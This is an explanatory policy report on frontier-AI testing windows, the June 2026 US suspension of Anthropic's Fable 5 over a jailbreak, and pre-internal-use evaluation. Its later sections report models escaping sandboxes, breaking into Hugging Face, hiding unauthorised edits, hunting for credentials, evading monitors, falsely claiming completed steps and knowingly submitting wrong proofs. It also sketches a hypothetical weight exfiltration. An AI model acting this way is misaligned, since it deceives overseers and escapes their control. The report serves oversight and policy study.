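The two confidence levels in the last row differ because five days of evaluation can support a comparison much better than a claim of safety. A single rating would hide that difference.

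METR already follows parts of this practice. For Mythos 5.2, METR gave the date of its observations, named its main evidence, and directed readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. In its report on Mythos 5, METR said a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

A report should also separate what the evaluators measured from what the developer told them. When METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A company can fill in such a checklist quickly, but readers have to trust the company's answers.

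If the developer can remove material, the report should say whether the developer removed any and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. METR secured the right to disclose both for its October assessment of Anthropic and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

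## How fast can a government act when a powerful model arrives?

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market about a day after a cabinet member heard of a weakness in one of them. It lifted its restrictions 18 days later. Later in June it got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before launch without issuing an order.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of hacking tasks.

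Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 itself. Its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up during a White House call about something else, and officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction of the events in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

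Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and that the call included no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

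Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, a figure given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The evidence behind the order

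Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave a more specific reason, saying that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also relayed a report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

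Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tried the tasks from Amazon's report with other models, and many weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

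The retests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that nobody could have pushed the same technique further, which officials had to judge within a day. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the company stood to lose a great deal if it had.

The government's assessment is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view on 12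 June, the jailbreak alone does not explain the order. But CAISI may have reached it only during the following two weeks, and neither side has given a date.

Anthropic used those weeks to train a better classifier, a small AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The new version stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the model less useful.

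### A letter to one company

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS normally changes its rules through a public process that gives companies time to comment. With an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

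Export controls were a poor fit for a jailbreak because they gave Lutnick no direct way to stop an American from misusing Fable 5. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, since US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) warned that controls on the model could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix it. The order also did not restrict the other models that could perform the same tasks, including one from a Chinese company outside Lutnick's authority.

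Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein thought the framework was at least plausible. Sending a model's weights abroad is clearly an export of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

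Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but restricted every foreign national. The rules also require a "release" of technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The Commerce Department could respond that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But according to the essay, software raises the same problem. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough to make sharing software an export in the past.

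Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. No court ruled on the letter's legality. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, so it complied and argued afterwards. Another company that receives such a letter will face the same choice under the same unsettled law.

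### Suspicions of a political motive

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. He wrote that, if Anthropic's account is right, the order looks like an overreaction at best and a vendetta at worst.

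Security officials had other concerns, though. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

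The dispute with Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI, whose relations with the White House were much better, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. Officials made a request of OpenAI after giving Anthropic an ultimatum, but GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to wait. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much of the difference was due to hostility towards Anthropic and how much to the greater urgency of a model that anyone could already use.

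### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, and officials had seen a preview of its abilities. Two White House offices then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model was "Mythos-like".

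The published tests support that description only in part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits and used about a third as many output tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol completed AISI's simulated network The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Two equally capable models would show a gap that large by chance about 7% of the time. The security company Irregular judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

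About 20 partners got access to the model on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any of the changes affected the model itself.

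| Interval | Known testing | Gaps in the public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, before 9 June | Thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards by Anthropic, two governments and private testers | The government testers' share of the work |
| 11 to 12 June, from Jassy's call to the letter | None beyond Amazon's report | Whether officials checked the report themselves |
| 12 to 30 June (18 days) | Anthropic's retests on other models; CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards | Dates, methods and scores of CAISI's tests |
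| GPT-5.6, before 26 June | Several weeks of attacks on the safeguards by OpenAI; a preview for officials | What officials concluded from the preview |
| 26 June to 9 July (13 days) | CAISI's tests; further attacks by outside experts | CAISI's results and OpenAI's changes |

AISI and Irregular also tested Sol before its public release, but OpenAI does not give the dates, so their work could belong in either of the last two rows.

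OpenAI's delay was only five days shorter than the suspension of Fable 5, but it did much less damage. No customer had built a product on GPT-5.6, so no customer lost a product overnight. OpenAI still objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

In principle, OpenAI could have refused. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, makes pre-release testing voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI neither needed nor received permission for the wider launch, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described a "green light". But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening. Kessler later told Congress that companies know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow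 the voluntary route. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, therefore questions how voluntary the process is.

A government can act fastest by asking a company to cooperate, because a request needs no legal basis and both sides can change the terms in a phone call. Because requests are this informal, outsiders can find out very little about them, and they have no document to challenge in court and no standard to compare the decision with. Requests work only on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government.

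### Other emergency powers

The Defense Production Act lets a US president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and demand information about industries that matter for national defence. President Biden used the second power in October 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. During the contract dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions, but chose the supply-chain label instead. The Act works well for getting products and information from companies, but it offers no obvious way to stop a release.

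Economic sanctions reach further than export controls in one respect, because the Treasury already bans some cloud services for Russian customers. But according to Harvard Law Review, sanctions are an even weaker basis than export controls for an order like Lutnick's. The sanctions law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of a letter that imposes a new licence requirement on a single company.

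The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, too late for the Commission to use them on Fable 5 in June, and it does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal since.

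The Commission would probably act more slowly than Lutnick did. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it may first open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. An order based on that process would rest on much better evidence than Lutnick's letter, which was written within a day of a phone call. It would also apply only in the EU, while his letter cut off users everywhere. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the cutoff a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

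### What speed depended on

Lutnick could act in a day because the legal tool already existed and he could use it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic also ran the models on servers it controlled or rented, so it could switch them off in less than five hours.

BIS needed technical help to lift the order. CAISI had to test the safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. Anthropic has since promised to assign staff to work with government evaluators during future tests, and to give those evaluators earlier access to models and safeguards.

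Earlier access would help, but the government had already helped test Fable 5 before launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Three days later it treated the model as a threat. The two sides had not agreed on how to decide which jailbreaks were serious, although Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find some.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's retests are right. Officials could have run much the same comparison on the day of the letter, since most of the other models were publicly available. Anthropic had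 found by that evening that GPT-5.5 could do what the report showed.

The decision to let the models return was the hardest part to speed up. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", with no date for a review. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that even after the partial clearance on 26 June, it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls.

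The government could have acted just as fast on 12 June with an order that expired after a week unless officials produced test results. CAISI would have had until 19 June, which was enough time to compare Fable 5 with the other models, though perhaps not to test a new classifier. If officials had found a real danger, they could have renewed the order with evidence that Anthropic, and if necessary a court, could examine.

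## How much time do laws and official frameworks set aside for testing?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union makes a developer wait a set number of days before releasing a finished model. Two official texts do mention periods of about four weeks. An American executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model, and the EU's code of practice gives 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

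The table also includes a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, two state laws, and three proposals in Congress that had not become law by 4 December 2026.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What the developer tests or reports | Must release wait? | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before it | Lets the government test hacking ability | No | None |
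| White House Accord (voluntary) | Fixed dates: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None for testing | Safety team, outside auditor, minimum controls, board review | No | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Size of the training run, then release in the EU | Two weeks to notify; 20 business days for most evaluations | Risk assessment and a model report | If the developer finds the risks unacceptable | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
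| California's SB 53 | Release | None | Public report by the day of release | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Release | None | Much the same as in California | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Release | None | Report by the day of release | Only under an emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
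| MONITOR Act (bill) | Planned release | Until approval | Checks by independent organisations | Yes | Government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Planned internal or external use | Until the model meets government standards | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Civil penalties; government can block the model |

### From 90 days to "up to 30"

President Trump planned to sign a broader executive order on 21 May 2026. The unsigned draft gave the government 90 days with each model, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump postponed the signing, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI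 Cyber Threats*). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the change to concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness in AI, where China is the main rival. Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Summaries often describe this as a 30-day review before release, but 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the order.

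The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before its general release. The government could keep testing during such a gap, but the order doesn't require a gap or specify its length.

The order covers only hacking. Agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model far ahead in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

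According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay for more testers.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but the government did not publish the framework. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A coalition was still asking for the text on 9 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation,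 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't tell whether officials ask for the full 30 days, or how long the NSA takes to decide that a model is covered.

The Next Web notes that companies can decline the review without penalty, though the June shutdown of Anthropic's models may make them hesitate.

### Deadlines without a testing period

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It originally had no dates.

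*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

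These deadlines are for setting up an organisation, and none of them sets aside time for evaluators to test a model. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a first audit took six months, a company that released a model every twelve weeks would have released two more before the auditor reported.

The Accord could still affect testing time indirectly. A company could write a minimum evaluation window into its January standards, and the auditor could check whether the company kept to it. But each company would choose its own window. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the Accord into binding rules.

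### Europe's 20 business days

The EU's requirements apply much earlier in a model's development than those of the American regimes. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should know about a frontier model long before launch. It does not get test results that early, because there is no model to test yet.

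The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets out the details of testing. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories assess a model's most serious risks before release and release it only if they judge those risks acceptable. By the day of release, they send a model report explaining that judgement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report on the day of release and the full report up to 15 business days later.

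The code's 20 business days is the only official figure for how long an evaluation should take. Outside evaluators have typically had about five working days, roughly a quarter of that.

Under the code, 20 days suit most evaluations but not necessarily all, so a company can still justify a shorter period. This is reasonable for a small update to a familiar model, but it would be hard to defend after a sudden capability jump, when evaluators need time to develop new tests as well as run the old ones.

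The code's rule on acceptable risk could delay a launch longer than any set waiting period, because the delay lasts until the company has fixed the problem. But the company applies the rule to itself, with a launch date in mind. The Commission can question its conclusion and fine a company that breaks the Act.

After a serious incident, the code's deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

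| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health or property | 15 days |

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model by the day they release it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that gave outside evaluators only three days could therefore comply by describing their involvement.

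The law can delay a release indirectly by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model without them violates the law. The length of the delay depends on what the company promised, and many of those promises are vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, so New York also relies mainly on publication. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

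IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the state laws cap total liability at between $1 million and $3 million. Fines of that size are probably more likely to get a large company to publish a report, which costs it little, than to postpone a launch.

### What three bills would change

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report on a new model before or at release, as in California (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The bill reached the House on 23 July and went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

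The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as broad, with provisions on subjects from AI literacy to international standards. Its rules for frontier models were very similar in scope to the state laws, according to IAPP. The July version kept the timing of the release report but cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

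An earlier version of Trahan's bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that published a model's report 15 days after releasing the model could be fined up to $15 million for that violation, compared with $1 million in California. The government could also issue emergency orders. The revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

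The MONITOR Act would change timing much more, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. Senator Adam Schiff announced the act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

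Any approval system needs a rule for what happens when the reviewers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a plan for mandatory tests by CAISI that lets developers go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. Such a requirement does little unless the agency has enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. Requiring developers to wait until the review is finished protects the public when the agency is slow, but could delay harmless models for months.

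A short calculation shows how much staff either rule would need. If reviews begin at a steady rate, then on average

models under review = new models per week × weeks per review

The Atlantic Council's commissioners counted about one new frontier model every two weeks. If each review took four weeks, equivalent to the EU's 20 business days, an agency reviewing every model would have about two under review at any time. If each took 90 days, it would have six or seven. CAISI might manage two at once, but six would require several teams that can each run long agent tasks. The number under review would rise further if reviewers needed extra time after a capability jump.

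Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the bill as a minimum standard that states could add to.

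Hashim and colleagues think the proposal's biggest problem is how slowly it would take effect. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's last two major updates to Claude Fable came out ten to twelve weeks apart. A company releasing a model every twelve weeks would release six more before the new testing rules applied.

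### A jump ten days before launch

Suppose an American company plans to launch a model worldwide on Thursday 11 February 2027. On Monday 1 February, its tests show that the model's hacking ability is seven months ahead of the trend. The company is large enough that every law in the table applies to it, has signed the EU code and the Accord, and notified the Commission during training. The last three rows cover bills, treated here as if they were fully in force.

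| Regime | What the company must do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer the government access | Access from 1 February would reach 30 days on 3 March |
| White House Accord | Nothing new; its auditor and minimum controls should already be in place | 31 December and 31 January |
| EU AI Act and code | Decide whether the risks are acceptable and send a model report | By 11 February, or an interim report then and the full one by 4 March |
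| California's SB 53 | Publish a report on the model and follow its own framework | By 11 February |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | By 11 February |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Report on the model; obey any emergency order | By 11 February; an order could come on any day |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval | Launch waits until approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Pass the government's tests | Before staff use the model, and again before launch |

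Under existing rules, the company could launch on 11 February if it judged the risks acceptable and had kept the promises in its framework, which would leave eight working days for further tests. If it wanted to follow the EU's figure of twenty business days, testing from 1 February would end on Friday 26 February, and it could launch on Monday 1 March, 18 days late. It could also launch on time in the United States and keep testing for a European launch in March, since the EU's duties apply to release on the European market.

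To give the American government a full 30 days without moving the launch, the company would have had to provide access on 12 January, almost three weeks before it discovered the jump. That is possible only if the company offers access routinely, since a review that starts when a company becomes worried will nearly always start too late.

If the jump were in biology instead, the executive order would not apply, but the European and state rules still would, because they cover several kinds of catastrophic risk.

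The deadlines for reporting incidents would not help before launch either, because a worrying test result is usually not an incident. Suppose the company launches on time, and on Monday 15 February the model deceives the company's monitors and copies its own weights to an outside server. New York would require a report by 18 February, the EU code by 20 February and California by 2 March, assuming the event meets the states' definition of a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers in the July FRONTIER Act require no actual harm, which would let the government hear about some failures earlier, though still only after something had gone wrong.

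### The objection to longer reviews

The industry's main objection is that a long review gives rivals time to catch up. This objection helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and it has some merit. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a 90-day review of Fable 5 would still have been running when its successor was ready. Chinese companies would not have to wait, and their best open-weight models are only months behind. Longer reviews would also delay cyber defenders' access to new tools, as OpenAI complained over GPT-5.6.

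Companies object to audits and data sharing as well as the number of days. Industry critics of the June draft complained about its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sharing more data with more reviewers creates more chances for secrets to leak. The Congressional Research Service similarly raises the concern that, under the executive order, government systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target.

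Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* replies that testers must establish how dangerous a model is before it reaches the public, and that the government must have the final say on standards. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, similarly said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a model is widely used. A rule covering every American developer would also shift their relative positions less than a delay that one company accepts alone, although it would not bind Chinese developers.

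How much a review delays a model's release depends mostly on when the review starts. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before its release to selected organisations. If the government had also received the model on 24 February, a 30-day review would have ended on 26 March, 12 days before the release, and caused no delay. A 90-day review would have ended on 25 May and delayed the release by 48 days.

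The objection is therefore much stronger against 90 days than against 30, at least for a company that first uses its models internally for several weeks. But reviewers who began on 24 February would have needed to keep some of their 30 days for the final version, because most of the jump did not appear in an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

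## Should tests come before internal use?

Even a government review of Claude Mythos Preview that began on 24 February would have run while Anthropic's staff were already using the model. Before release, a model may write the company's code, run experiments and work on internal systems with wide permissions. If it is dangerous when used this way, a test that finishes just before launch comes weeks too late.

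### Dangers that don't need customers

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists three ways a powerful model could harm the public while it is still private. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it without any outsider knowing what it can do, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but it could come too late to prevent these harms.

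A company that discovers misuse or misbehaviour can stop using the model. This does less to prevent theft, because thieves can take the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities and have strong security in place before they train it. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still thinks tests before public release are probably necessary.

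*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, adds a commercial argument. AI research may be the most valuable use of an advanced model, because good researchers are scarce. A company that uses its best model this way can build the next one sooner, so it may gain more by keeping the model from rivals than by selling it. Some models might then never leave the company, and tests tied to release would never happen for them.

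The report's worst case is a scheming model that works on its own successors, or on the safety research meant to catch it. It could gain more access with each task while nobody outside knew it existed. In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged how little outsiders knew about internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so outsiders can be harmed while a developer is still testing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR studied OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic and concluded that models at all four could start small "rogue deployments" in which they pursue their own goals.

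Stix and colleagues recommend tests for scheming before internal use, and rules on which employees may use a model and for what. They also want companies to give selected government agencies a system card before internal use. Existing law may already cover some of this. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. The draft SAFE AI Act would remove this doubt by requiring government tests before staff use a model.

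### Anthropic's 24 hours

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could immediately use early versions in coding tools that let a model take many actions without asking permission. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic worried that a misaligned model might damage its internal systems, so it kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours. Only a small group had access, and specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time.

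Anthropic ran the model through simulated scenarios, and in some runs suppressed its awareness of being tested. It checked whether the model could get past safeguards or was hiding dangerous abilities. It also replayed a week of real coding requests from its staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before they lifted the block on internal use.

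The team recommended going ahead. It had found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and the model had refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But the model was better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult math problems.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour. In a later test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then, unprompted, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Early versions also searched the memory of running programs for login details, and in one case hid changes to files the model had no permission to edit. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use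 them.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long work sessions, where these behaviours appeared. A small test group cannot supply as wide a variety of tasks as a whole company. The deadline also led the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

The behaviour was also very rare. Early versions broke a rule and tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, or 1 in 100,000. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case at that rate, testers would need

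3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 interactions

The main automated audit in the model's system card used 2,300 sessions, which would have about a 2% chance of catching one. The chance may be higher because the audit's scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour. Still, extending the review from one day to a week would not have made detection likely.

Training contained a clue, because in about 0.01% of episodes the model used the same technique as in the escape to get around network restrictions and download data that gave it a shortcut. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar cheating before it let staff use the model, but could not tell whether the cheating would carry over to real work.

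In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that it should rehearse its tests on an even earlier version, so that technical faults do not use up the 24 hours. It is also building more tests that run inside its real coding tools. It considers the review worthwhile and says it will repeat it for future models.

The one-day delay was short compared with the 42 days between first internal use and release, and it gave Anthropic a reasonable check against a model that would openly attack the company on its first day. Anthropic found the subtler problems only by watching the model at work, which is a good reason to widen a model's permissions in steps. A company could start with a few users and tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, and give the model broader access only after it has behaved well under monitoring.

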